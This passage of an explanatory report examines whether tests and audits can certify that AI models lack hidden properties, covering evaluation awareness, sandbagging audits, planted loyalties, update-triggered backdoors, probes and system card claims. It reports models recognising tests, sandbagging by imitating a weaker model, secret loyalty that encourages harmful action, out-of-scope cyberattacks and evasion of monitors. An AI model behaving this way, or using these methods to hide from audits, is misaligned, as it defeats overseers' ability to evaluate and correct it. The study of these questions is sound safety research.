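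None of this work yet gives a developer a value for π. AISI still lists two questions as open problems: which choices of optimiser and architecture make training more likely to produce deceptive behaviour, and how likely language models are to develop it. It also says that most current explanations of failures on unfamiliar inputs were devised after the failures and could not have predicted them.

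## What if two models pass every test alike but differ in the property?

Finding a rare trigger takes many queries, but each query at least rules out one possible trigger. Further queries can't distinguish a model with the hidden property from one without it if both would answer all of them identically. This happens when a model misbehaves only in circumstances that the tester can't create, or when the property has no effect on the model's present behaviour.

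### Two theorems with one construction

Santos-Grueiro considers models that receive some signal about whether a test is under way. The signal might be a style of prompt or a tool that doesn't quite work, and it need not be reliable. The main theorem has three assumptions:

- the tester sees behaviour on only a finite set of interaction histories;
- the hypothesis space contains models whose behaviour can depend on the signal;
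- two models in the space behave identically on the tested histories but differently on others.

It concludes that no test confined to those histories can tell the two models apart, because both produce every transcript equally often.

The third assumption is that a lookalike exists, so the theorem doesn't prove that one does. The proof doesn't need the second assumption, because it works for any two models that satisfy the third, whether or not they use a signal. Santos-Grueiro separately shows that such behaviour is possible by training a version of Llama-3.2-3B. The model complied perfectly when prompts made the evaluation explicit, but not when they only implied it.

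Liu, in *Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions*, uses the same construction for AI agents. The aim is to certify that a model's risk in deployment is below some limit. Suppose that deployment includes a set B of histories that the test never reaches, and that models in the hypothesis space can behave in any way on B. An unsafe model can then match a safe one on everything the tester can reach and still fail on B, so no number of test episodes is enough to certify the claim. If the test reaches B only rarely, the tester needs about as many episodes as for a rare trigger.

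Both results distinguish inputs the tester hasn't tried yet from inputs she can't produce, though mathematically they add little to the point that tests don't cover untried inputs. In Santos-Grueiro's example, an agent has to get past lava. Visible guardrails surround the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but in only half of those in deployment. An agent that takes the safe path when it sees guardrails and a risky shortcut otherwise would pass every test. The rule of three would put its failure rate below 0.3% on layouts like those in the test. But it would take the shortcut in about half the layouts in deployment, and testing a million more layouts with guardrails would not reveal this.

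Liu concludes that behavioural tests can certify deployment only with *bridge assumptions*, which link the tested histories to the untested ones. Examples include structural restrictions on the model, such as the limits on degree or number of states discussed earlier, and trusted evidence other than behaviour. The tester can also extend the test to reach B, if possible.

One possible bridge assumption is that the model can't tell testing from deployment. Santos-Grueiro works out how much this would help. Let I be the mutual information (in natural-logarithm units) between everything the model observes and whether it is in testing or deployment, with the two equally likely. Let V be the largest difference between testing and deployment in the probability of any kind of response. Then

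V ≤ √(2I).

V is also at most 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the probability that the best possible guesser, seeing what the model sees, correctly guesses whether an input comes from testing or deployment. With *p* at 51%, a model that fails on 1% of test inputs fails on at most 3% of deployment inputs. To guarantee a difference below one in a thousand, *p* would have to be below 50.05%.

### How well models recognise tests

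Current language models do much better than that. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts of evaluations and 333 of real use, mostly chats and coding sessions. They showed the transcripts to 12 models and asked up to five questions about each, such as whether the exchange looked like part of a benchmark. Each transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation.

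Li and colleagues measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a random evaluation transcript scores higher than a random transcript of real use, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model did best in each of the three closed-source families. At an AUROC of 0.89, a suitable cut-off would sort at least 76% of transcripts correctly if both kinds were equally common. A model with that much information could behave very differently in testing and deployment, since V could be above 0.5.

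These figures partly depend on the choice of transcripts. Among transcripts of real use, differences between the models that wrote them accounted for 11% of the variation in scores, and every judge scored text by Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use. The transcripts also came from public sources, which may not resemble any developer's traffic.

Models often mention tests unprompted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes tests by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest effort setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, the figure was 50.6%. Apollo saw low rates of misbehaviour, but did not consider them substantial evidence about Astra's alignment because of this awareness and the short testing period.

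Anthropic declined to report full results from testing Claude Haiku 4.5 for blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime, because the model had often recognised that it was being tested (system card, quoted in Willison 2025). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model for the same reason. In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned evaluations significantly more often than earlier models. Counting such mentions understates awareness, because Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 did not always put its awareness into words.

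A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, with Astra or the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol writing the final turn. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation in 9.6% of cases and Sol's in 2.8%. Astra also received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model had shown awareness, Astra received about 57% fewer, so awareness that the models put into words doesn't explain its better result. Unspoken awareness might still explain it. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers changed models' safety-relevant behaviour by altering their internal representations of being in a test.

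Awareness of being tested can also make failures harder to interpret. When the UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges, the model attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 samples. It did so in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the Institute did not yet know how much this influenced the model's actions. If Astra attacked only when it correctly judged the targets to be fake, these failures would be much weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. A failure proves that the model misbehaves in the test, but concluding that it would misbehave in deployment also requires a bridge assumption.

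### Why realistic tests are hard to build

Tests of dangerous behaviour have to be safe, which limits the obvious remedy of making tests look exactly like real use. A tester who suspects that a model would steal from a bank can't give it control of a real bank's accounts to find out. A deployed model needs some real power to be useful, and a capable model might notice the difference. A staged deployment also has to be safe, so it has the same problem. It is hard even to measure whether the model would notice, since nobody has data on its behaviour in the dangerous setting before it is deployed there.

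Replaying real tasks comes close to solving this for ordinary work. In OpenAI's simulation, another language model generated the software tools' responses. When GPT-5.6 Sol had to pick the real record from a pair, it chose Astra's replayed version 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. But a more capable judge might do better, and past tasks don't include opportunities that only a more powerful model would get.

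Testers can't fake every input. Evan Hubinger's 2023 essay *When can we trust model evaluations?* recounts an example from Paul Christiano in which a model looks for the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors nobody has published. Suppose the model misbehaves only when an input contains those factors. The model can check proposed factors by multiplying them, but the tester can't produce the right ones, so she couldn't try the trigger even if she knew exactly what it was.

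Such a model would also behave well in nearly all real use, until somebody learned to factor the number. In general, the stronger the evidence of deployment needed to trigger misbehaviour, the fewer chances a model has to misbehave, but a few may be enough. Suppose one real conversation in a million contains an unmistakable sign of deployment, and the rest look just like tests. The AUROC would then be almost exactly 0.5, and V could be no more than one in a million. At a billion conversations a day, the model could still misbehave in a thousand.

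### What different evaluations assume

Hubinger distinguishes evaluations of capability, which ask whether a model could do something if it tried, from evaluations of alignment, which ask when it would actually try. The essay describes four methods and the main assumption behind each:

| Method | Key assumption | What it can evaluate |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model as it is | It does not game the test | Capability and alignment |
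| Train it on the task by reinforcement learning, then test | It does not avoid trying actions that training would reward ("exploration hacking") | Mainly capability |
| Train it on examples from the same distribution as the test, then test | It does not manipulate how training changes it ("gradient hacking") | Capability |
| Assess how well people understand its internal workings | Not yet known | Possibly alignment |

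Training a model on the task makes it harder for the model to hide an ability, because training should remove a habit of failing on purpose. But reinforcement learning can only reward what the model does, so a model that never tries the successful action can keep its ability hidden. Training on prepared examples avoids this problem, and Hubinger expects it to remain reliable until models are well beyond human ability, because a model would need detailed knowledge of how training affects its own weights to defeat it.

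But training a model to do something can't show whether it would have done it without the training. That leaves only the first of the three behavioural methods for evaluating alignment, and it depends on the assumption that the model isn't gaming the test. Hubinger points out that the reason to believe this must come from something other than tests of the same kind.

In 2023, Hubinger thought developers could mostly rely on capability evaluations for the time being, because models generally couldn't cause a catastrophe even if they tried. That is less reassuring now that OpenAI says Astra, with suitable tools and access, can find and exploit unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

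In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) explains why behaviour alone can't establish that a model is unable to recognise tests. An agent has to respond the same way to two inputs it can't tell apart, but if it can tell them apart, it may respond differently or act as though it can't. A test can therefore show that a model can tell two inputs apart, but it can't show that the model is unable to unless the model cooperates. Li and colleagues assume that models answer their questions honestly, and so treat their scores as an upper limit on awareness. Without that assumption, a low score doesn't establish low awareness.

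The same reasoning applies to whoever judges the responses. If a judge can't tell deliberate sabotage in a program from an honest mistake, a saboteur and a careless programmer can get the same verdicts even when the test covers every input. Mahran shows that adding a judge helps only if the new judge can distinguish some pair of inputs that none of the existing judges can.

### Properties that appear only after an update

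For some properties, even a perfect judge who saw a model's response to every possible input could not tell whether the model had them. Bakman and colleagues, who trained the "hair-trigger" models described earlier, prove that no amount of querying can certify that a model will still avoid a set of forbidden responses after one training step. Their theorem covers any non-empty set of forbidden responses and any update data, harmless or not, under some regularity conditions on the network.

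The proof relies on the fact that different weights can compute the same function. A tiny network shows how this works. It multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. With weights of 1 and 1, or of 10 and 0.1, the output always equals the input, so no query can tell the two versions apart. Now suppose that one training step uses the input 1, that a lower output would reduce the loss at a rate of one unit per unit, and that the step size is 0.01. The step lowers each weight by 0.01 times the other weight:

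| Weights before | Output for input 1 | Weights after | Output for input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.99 and 0.99 | about 0.98 |
| 10 and 0.1 | 1 | 9.999 and 0 | 0 |

In the proof, the weights form two matrices, W₁ and W₂. Bakman and colleagues replace them with AW₁ and W₂A⁻¹, where A is any invertible matrix. The product stays the same, so the network responds as before, but training now changes its responses differently. With the right choice of A, one training step makes the network give a particular forbidden response to a particular input. According to Bakman and colleagues, a hidden layer with *h* units can conceal up to *h* − 1 such responses at once.

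Their experiments used training instead of this construction, and the results went beyond harmful requests. On a test of facts it was supposed to have forgotten, one fragile version of Llama-3.2-3B scored 0 before the update and 1, the maximum, after it. In a version trained to become dishonest, accuracy on trivia questions fell from 55% to 6%. The researchers also taught models random sequences that would appear only after an update. The number of sequences they could conceal in a model grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights they trained. But the method failed with a tenth of the main experiment's step size. The resulting models either misbehaved before the update or did not become misaligned because of it.

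Unlike the networks in the proof, the trained models don't match clean ones on every input, so a thorough enough test might expose them. Bakman and colleagues reply that an attacker could include any fixed benchmark in the training data. That is a good reason not to rely on a published benchmark, but it is less convincing for new tests the attacker hasn't seen.

A developer who plans a particular update can apply it first and then test the result. The theorem doesn't prevent this, although the usual difficulties of testing still apply to the new model. The theorem matters more when customers train the model on their own data or when the model keeps learning in use, because the developer can't test every version in advance. Assuming that nobody arranged the weights to misbehave after an update may not be enough. Bakman and colleagues cite research in which overtraining on as few as ten harmless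 examples undid a model's refusals.

### Predicting an agent from its world model

The lookalikes above exist because nothing connects a model's behaviour in the test to its behaviour elsewhere. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, examine a bridge assumption that does connect them, namely that the agent acts on a consistent model of the world. More exactly, they assume that

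- the agent behaves as if it had a causal model of its environment and chose the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model;
- the agent is "grounded", meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where people have observed it;
- observers can measure the utility that it pursues, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Their running example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Observers know how well each works in the current population. A new drug will set every patient's blood pressure to a particular value, and the observers want to know which treatment the AI will then choose.

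The data show how well each treatment worked for patients who already had that blood pressure. They don't show what the AI believes would happen to the other patients if the drug changed theirs. Let *q* be the share of patients who already had the value, under either treatment, and let *a* and *b* be the average utility of treatments A and B for these patients. In the AI's model, A's expected utility with the drug is at least *qa*, which assumes that A is useless for everyone else. B's is at most *qb* + (1 − *q*), which assumes that B works perfectly for everyone else. The AI's preference for A over B is therefore at least

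q(a − b) − (1 − q).

If this expression is positive, the AI won't choose B, whatever else it believes. The observers have then certified that the AI won't make that choice in a situation they have never seen. Bellot and colleagues prove that no better bound is possible. If the expression isn't positive, some world model that fits all the data makes B at least as good as A.

In their example, *q* is 0.4, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.5, so the lower bound is −0.4. Observers can't rule out B, although A worked twice as well among patients with that blood pressure. No result could have ruled it out with *q* at 0.4, because *a* − *b* can't exceed 1. The formula shows how large A's advantage has to be:

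| Share of observed cases that already match the new situation (*q*) | Advantage that A must exceed to rule out B |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | none is large enough |
| 60% | 0.67 |
| 80% | 0.25 |
| 95% | 0.05 |
| 99% | 0.01 |

The bounds are therefore most useful when the new situation was common in the observed data. Data from several environments can narrow them, and small errors in the AI's model widen them. In the example, an error of up to 0.1 in the model's probabilities lowers the bound from −0.4 to −0.55. If the AI knows that the environment has changed, but observers don't know how it interprets the change, they can't rule out any decision.

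*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that agents which generalise well enough across tasks must have a world model encoded in their behaviour. The proof covers only environments that the agent can fully observe, and doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. Bellot and colleagues' first assumption is therefore stronger than this result. The assumption also excludes an agent that maximises utility except when it sees a secret string, unless the exception itself follows from the agent's model and utility.

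The third assumption causes the most trouble for a tester who worries about hidden aims. Suppose the medical AI pursues its own measure of health instead of the one observers record. If the AI's measure indicates health at least 90% of the time when the recorded one does, the lower bound in the example becomes −0.64. If observers know nothing about how the two measures are related, the bound falls to −1, the lowest possible value, and no amount of data improves it. The agent that ran past the coin illustrates the problem, because its training levels revealed very little about how its aim was related to the reward. A tester must already know something about the agent's aim to use these bounds.

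## Do audits find a property planted on purpose, and does looking inside help?

Researchers can train a model to have a hidden property, then have auditors who don't know what it is examine the model and report what they find. The researchers know the right answer, so they can mark the report. Over many audits, the share of correct reports estimates the detection probability *d*. If the researchers include clean models, they also learn how often the auditors raise false alarms.

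*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an early audit, three of four teams found the hidden aim of Anthropic's model that puts chocolate in sushi. With only four teams, this result is consistent with any true success rate from 19% to 99%. Auditors did worse in later audits, which involved more models or more attempts.

### Loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, studied versions of Qwen-2.5-Instruct with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, each secretly loyal to one politician. If a user has extreme views and wants to act on them in a way that would help its politician, the model encourages harmful action. Otherwise it behaves like an ordinary assistant. In conversations written to meet these conditions, the models showed the loyalty about 70% of the time. When the conversation favoured a different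 politician, they showed it at most once in 100 conversations.

The auditors used five fixed methods. They asked the model about its loyalty, wrote the start of its reply, wrote the start of its private notes, removed the chat format so that it simply continued a text, or let it write the user's messages as well as its own. For each method, model and level of information, they collected 30 completions, using ten prompts three times each. A language model flagged suspicious completions, and the researchers checked these by hand. About a third of the flags were mistaken. The table gives the verified detections as a share of the 150 completions from all five methods:

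| What the auditors know | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The same, plus what activates this loyalty | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Whom the model favours, but not what activates the loyalty | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Both | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

A method that works one time in twenty would still find nothing in only 30 independent completions about 21% of the time. But the first three rows contain 1,350 completions without a verified detection, so the methods can't have worked often.

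Each piece of information given to the auditors narrows the hypotheses they have to test. An auditor who suspects that the model is loyal to a particular politician can compare its behaviour towards that politician and others. With full information, the five methods drew out the 7-billion-parameter model's loyalty in 18% of completions when they named the right politician, and in 4% to 8% when they named one of four others. An auditor without a suspect could run this comparison for every candidate, but Lamerton and Roger think that would take too many audits for even a moderately broad set. Testing 1,000 politicians under 100 possible activation conditions, with 20 audits for each combination, would take two million audits.

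They also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds longer conversations with the model, to run 20 audits of each model at each level. With full information, people who read the transcripts saw the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of audits of the three loyal models. They also saw loyal-looking behaviour in 70% of audits of the unmodified 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 40% for its loyal version, because extreme prompts can draw extreme replies even from a model with no loyalty. With 20 audits each, the difference between 70% and 40% may be due to chance, but an auditor who relied on this behaviour could not have cleared the unmodified model. After checks by hand, the five fixed methods produced no false alarms on unmodified models.

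### Models that hide an ability

The UK's AI Security Institute ran an audit that was harder because some of the models were clean. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, describe five models, two of which were "sandbagging", meaning that they did worse on some tests than they could. A password restored their full performance, which let the organisers confirm that they had the ability. The organisers also gave some models harmless but odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

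In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers that the model computes internally while it processes a text. Here the probes gave scores for deception. In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. These were their stated probabilities that each model was sandbagging:

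| Model | Truth | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | clean | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | clean | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | clean | 95% | 95% |

The auditors probably exaggerated some of these figures, because the rules required at least 90% for a sandbagger and at most 50% for a clean model. But they were right about only one model in the first phase and two in the second. They would have been right about three if they had called every model clean. After the first phase they wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was a sandbagger.

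Cedar was hard to catch because, without its password, it imitated a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and so made the mistakes a genuinely weak model would make. Yew was that weaker model, with extra layers that only made it look bigger. The two looked nearly alike, and the auditors got both wrong. They had expected Yew to be more capable and found its failures suspicious.

Looking inside would have helped with Cedar. The probes gave it high deception scores on many tasks, a more consistent pattern than in any other model. But the probes also reacted to double negatives in Baobab and Oak, and on Oak they gave no higher scores when the model was sandbagging than when it had its password. The auditors didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them, which seems reasonable given the information they had.

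Training worked better. The auditors trained the model repeatedly on one correct solution to a task. Cedar's scores then rose sharply across several tasks, which revealed that it was sandbagging. The same method would have raised Oak's score on its one sandbagged task by about 35 percentage points, but the auditors ran out of time to try it. Training also raised Baobab's score on a set of science questions by 10 points, although Baobab was not sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend training more as a way to remove sandbagging than as a way to detect it.

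The researchers had also held a practice round with five simpler models, in which the auditors caught one of two sandbagging models and raised no false alarms. The result of such a game depends heavily on how hard the people planting the property try to win. The researchers don't claim to have measured a detection rate, since they had ten models and one team of auditors.

### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

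AuditBench allows repeated audits of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and all were trained not to confess. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, audits each version 16 times with each set of tools and makes ten guesses at the end of each audit. An audit succeeds if any guess is right.

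With nothing but an ordinary chat, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tools were behavioural. In each of them, a second language model writes many varied prompts for one way of questioning the model:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Varied conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
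| Varied openings for the model's own replies | 51.6% |
| Internal: pushing the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Sheshadri and colleagues tested five internal tools, including sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into features that people can often interpret. How much these tools helped depended on how the audited model had been trained. For models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had only the weaker training against confessing, the internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models that had learned from example conversations, they made almost no difference. With the stronger training against confessing, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points. The hardest models to audit had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training. On these models, the average success rate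 across tools was 22.2%, and no tool of any kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

A behavioural tool can find a planted behaviour without searching for its trigger. In one case, the planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic and treat everyone else normally. An auditor in an ordinary chat rarely thought to claim such a job, and none of the internal tools helped. But when the auditor had the model write the *user's* messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. Following this up, the auditor found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another. The counting argument for rare triggers doesn't apply here, because the text the model wrote contained a clue to the trigger.

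Sparse autoencoders helped in auditing a model that is biased against regulating AI. The auditor found the bias in one of 16 audits by chat alone and in eight with the autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance. It found the bias in 14 audits with another internal tool, which describes activations in words, and in 15 with each of two behavioural tools.

These figures measure what one auditor did with each tool, and the tools may have revealed more than it used. For a model that cheats on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder correctly picked out features related to competitive programming, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model from 2025, so a newer one might get more out of the internal tools.

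Success rates from different studies can't simply be compared, because they also depend on how sessions are marked and what the auditor is told. *Distill to Detect* (2026) reuses the same auditor, with 30 sessions per model, but counts a session as successful only if the final report names the exact preference, such as a liking for owls or for Fanta. It also tells the auditor to look for some kind of preference.

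All 56 models in AuditBench have a planted behaviour, so the benchmark measures detection but not false alarms. Suppose 1% of models have a behaviour like these and, generously, that clean models always pass. By Bayes' rule, passing an audit with a 58% detection rate lowers the probability of the behaviour from 1% to 0.42%. At the 22.2% detection rate for the hardest group, the probability falls only to 0.78%.

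### Planted and unplanned properties

A developer who applies these detection rates to her own model assumes that an unplanned property would be about as easy to find as a planted one, but it could be harder or easier. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's internal representations, so a property that developed gradually over the whole of training might be harder to find. Taylor and colleagues think real sandbaggers could be easier to detect than planted ones, because a model that has to reason its way to failing might reveal this in its written reasoning, while one that has learned the habit directly need not write anything down. They also think real sandbaggers could be harder to detect if they actively resisted.

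Planted properties also don't show how common unplanned ones are. The researchers decide how many of the models are bad, whether two in five or all 56, so the audits can't be used to estimate the prior probability π. Researchers can also plant only properties that somebody has thought of. If an auditor reports a real fault that nobody planted, the researchers may even mark the report as wrong. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that existing quirks of the original model complicate their scoring in this way.

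An audit that misses a planted property is more informative than one that finds it. Cedar passed a careful audit that relied mainly on behaviour, which proves that such an audit can miss a sandbagger.

### A probe of known quality

If a probe could recognise the internal state behind a hidden property, the tester would no longer have to judge the model's responses. Srivastava works out how many inputs she would need. Suppose the model has a trigger, and the probe fires on a share *t* of the inputs that contain it and on a share *f* of those that don't. The probe's quality is *t* − *f*, which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that fires equally often on both. If a share *p* of deployment inputs contain the trigger, the probe fires on a share

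q = tp + f(1 − p)

of them. The tester observes *q* and solves for *p*:

p = (q − f) / (t − f).

By Hoeffding's inequality, she can estimate *p* to within a margin *a*, with error probability η, from

n = ln(2/η) / (2(t − f)²a²)

independent inputs from deployment. For a margin of one percentage point and η = 5%, this is about 18,000 inputs with a perfect probe, 29,000 with a quality of 0.8 and 1.8 million with a quality of 0.1. The number doesn't depend on how rare the trigger was in testing.

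Srivastava also gives a bound for the average loss in deployment, 18 ln(12/η)/((t − f)²a²), but its proof has a mistake, because the way it corrects the average losses for the probe's errors fails in general. Suppose 10% of inputs contain the trigger, *t* is 90%, *f* is 10%, and the loss is 1 on inputs with the trigger and 0 on the rest. The true average loss is 0.1, but the corrected estimate approaches about 0.012 as the tester uses more inputs. The estimate of *p* doesn't use this correction, so the mistake doesn't affect it.

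To use the formula for *p*, the tester needs to know *t* and *f*. Suppose the probe fires on 0.2% of deployment inputs. If *f* is 0.2%, there is no sign of a trigger. If *f* is 0.1% and *t* is 90%, about 0.11% of inputs contain one, which is more than a million inputs a day for a model that answers a billion prompts a day. She can't find out which is true by collecting more deployment data. She needs to test the probe on inputs she already knows contain the trigger and on inputs she knows don't.

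Taylor and colleagues could do this because they had Cedar's password. A tester who fears an unknown trigger has no inputs that contain it, so she can't measure *t*. She could measure it on models with planted triggers and assume the result applies to hers. But if her model represents its trigger differently, its *t* might be no higher than *f*, and then a probe that flagged nothing would not be evidence that the model has no trigger.

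She also needs inputs from deployment, or from something very like it. In the 40-digit example, a probe that fires only when the trigger is present detects nothing until somebody enters the right string. It could detect the trigger during use, but it doesn't reduce the number of queries needed to certify the model before release. To reduce that number, a probe would have to react to something that a bad model does internally even on ordinary inputs.

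### The Black-Box Hypothesis

A probe reads only a small part of what goes on inside a model. Someone with the model's full description could instead try to work out from that whether the model ever misbehaves. Computer scientists have studied this question for Boolean circuits.

Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues (2017), in *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?*, examine a conjecture by Barak and colleagues that they call the Black-Box Hypothesis. It concerns properties of the *function* that a circuit computes, so two circuits with the same outputs must get the same verdict. It says that if a randomised algorithm can efficiently decide such a property by reading the circuit, another can efficiently decide it by querying the circuit, knowing only a limit on its size. ("Efficiently" means in time that grows at most polynomially with the circuit's size.) Chapman and Williams (2021), in *Black-Box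 Hypotheses and Lower Bounds*, call the hypothesis a major open problem.

Suppose an output of 1 stands for misbehaviour. Deciding whether a circuit ever outputs 1 is called Circuit-SAT. With queries alone, this takes time proportional to 2ⁿ for *n* input digits, as in the trigger example. If P = NP, someone who could read the circuit could decide it efficiently, and the hypothesis would be false. So if the hypothesis is true, P ≠ NP, and an auditor with the full description, like one with only queries, has no efficient method that can tell for every circuit whether it ever misbehaves.

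If the hypothesis is false, reading the circuit helps with at least one property, though not necessarily the one an auditor cares about. Impagliazzo and colleagues conjecture that it is false exactly when Circuit-SAT has a reasonably efficient algorithm, and they prove part of this. A method for detecting one property can sometimes be used to detect another. For example, suppose a method could determine, by reading a circuit, whether the number of inputs on which it misbehaves is odd. To find out whether the circuit misbehaves at all, we can add random conditions that an input must also meet before it counts. Valiant and Vazirani showed how to choose conditions that have a reasonable chance of leaving exactly one such input if there were any, which makes the count odd. If there were none, the count stays at zero however often we try. So a method for telling odd from even would also detect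 misbehaviour.

The argument extends to every non-trivial property that depends only on the *number* of inputs on which the circuit outputs 1. "It never misbehaves" is one such property, because it means that this number is zero. For some other properties, including any that hold only for functions with small circuits, a counterexample to the hypothesis would still give a Circuit-SAT algorithm substantially faster than trying every input.

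All of this concerns the hardest circuits, and reading can help enormously with simpler ones. A read-once branching program is a flowchart that checks each input digit at most once. The 40-digit trigger can be written as a flowchart that checks the digits one after another and leads to misbehaviour only if all of them match. Anyone who can see the flowchart can immediately trace the path to misbehaviour, while a tester limited to queries would need about a trillion of them. Reading brings no comparable gain for formulas that contain only AND and OR and use each digit once, because a tester can work out the whole formula with a number of queries proportional to *n*².

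The power of an auditor's methods also limits what she can establish. Chapman and Williams prove versions of the hypothesis for weak analysts, such as circuits with only a few layers of gates. They build a circuit that first does a calculation too hard for the analyst, then behaves like a good circuit or a bad one depending on the result. The analyst can't tell which, because that would amount to doing the calculation. These shallow circuits therefore can't decide any property of a general circuit's function, except trivial ones that hold for every circuit or for none.

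Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some planted behaviour escapes any efficient inspection, even by someone who has the model's complete description.

### What internal access changes

A tester with all the weights knows exactly which model she has, so in principle she doesn't need to restrict the hypothesis space. She can answer some questions by calculating from the weights. For example, the two tiny networks that responded identically before an update and differently after it have different weights, from which she can calculate what the update will do to each. For a large model, however, working out whether it ever misbehaves may take as long as trying every input.

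Auditors therefore rely on something more manageable, such as a probe's score or a list of features. A bad model can still pass the audit if it gives both the same responses and the same internal readings as a clean one. Looking inside leaves at most as many of these lookalikes as behavioural tests alone, and perhaps far fewer, which is an advantage. But to issue a certificate, the tester must still exclude them, which requires an assumption about how models represent things, for example that any model which deceives people has activations that her probe would classify as deceptive.

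With internal access, auditors therefore need an assumption about the model's internal representations instead of its behaviour on untested inputs, unless the model is simple enough to analyse completely. The new assumption may be easier to defend, because researchers can examine and alter representations directly but can't observe responses to inputs nobody has tried. So far, though, the audits give it mixed support. Taylor and colleagues' probes detected the deception in Cedar but not in Oak, even though both were versions of the same original model.

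## What do developers and regulators claim on the strength of passed tests?

Developers have no certificate that a model lacks a hidden property when they decide whether to release it. They publish their reasons in system cards and, in Anthropic's case, in longer risk reports that cover all its models. Some of their conclusions give a rate, some report only what a search found, and some state that a property is absent. A claim of absence needs far more support than a report of what a search found.

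### The wording of system cards

Three recent examples are Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra:

| Model | Developer's wording | Kind of claim | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | Evading safety controls in "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions" | Rate | Monitors catch most cases |
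| Mythos 5.1 | Monitoring "did not find any instances of sandbagging" | Evidence | The model could not have hidden it |
| Mythos 5.1 | "does not cross the CB-2 threshold" | Absence | Testers brought out the model's full ability |
| Opus 5.5 | "no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities" | Evidence | The tests would have revealed the ability |
| Astra | "roughly half as many flags" as GPT-5.6 Sol | Comparison of rates | Monitors catch the same share of both models' misbehaviour |

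The assumption in the last row may not hold, because OpenAI also reports that Astra's "monitorability has decreased" relative to Sol. If monitors miss a larger share of Astra's misbehaviour than of Sol's, the fall in flags overstates the improvement.

For sandbagging, Anthropic states the bridge assumption openly. Its risk argument begins with the claim that models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". If a model can't hide its misbehaviour, failing to find any is good evidence that there is little. In LinuxArena, one of Anthropic's tests of this assumption, Mythos 5.1 succeeded without detection in 13.9% of attempts with extended reasoning on and 22% with it off. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, had reached 15% in both settings against an older monitor. Anthropic concludes that its claim is not significantly weaker than before, but treats such results as weak evidence that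 Mythos 5.1 may be harder to monitor.

The CB-2 threshold concerns new chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if it can stand in for the few specialists whose expertise a well-resourced team would otherwise need. Anthropic writes that it has "determined" that Mythos 5.1 does not cross it, although in the card's summary Anthropic holds this judgement "with some uncertainty". The main evidence is that experts found serious weaknesses, such as few original ideas and poor strategic judgement. The conclusion follows only if these weaknesses would stop a real project and better prompting would not remove them. To bring out more of the model's ability, the red-teamers used an earlier version without the usual safety training. That version still occasionally refused or underperformed, but Anthropic believes this does not significantly affect the result.

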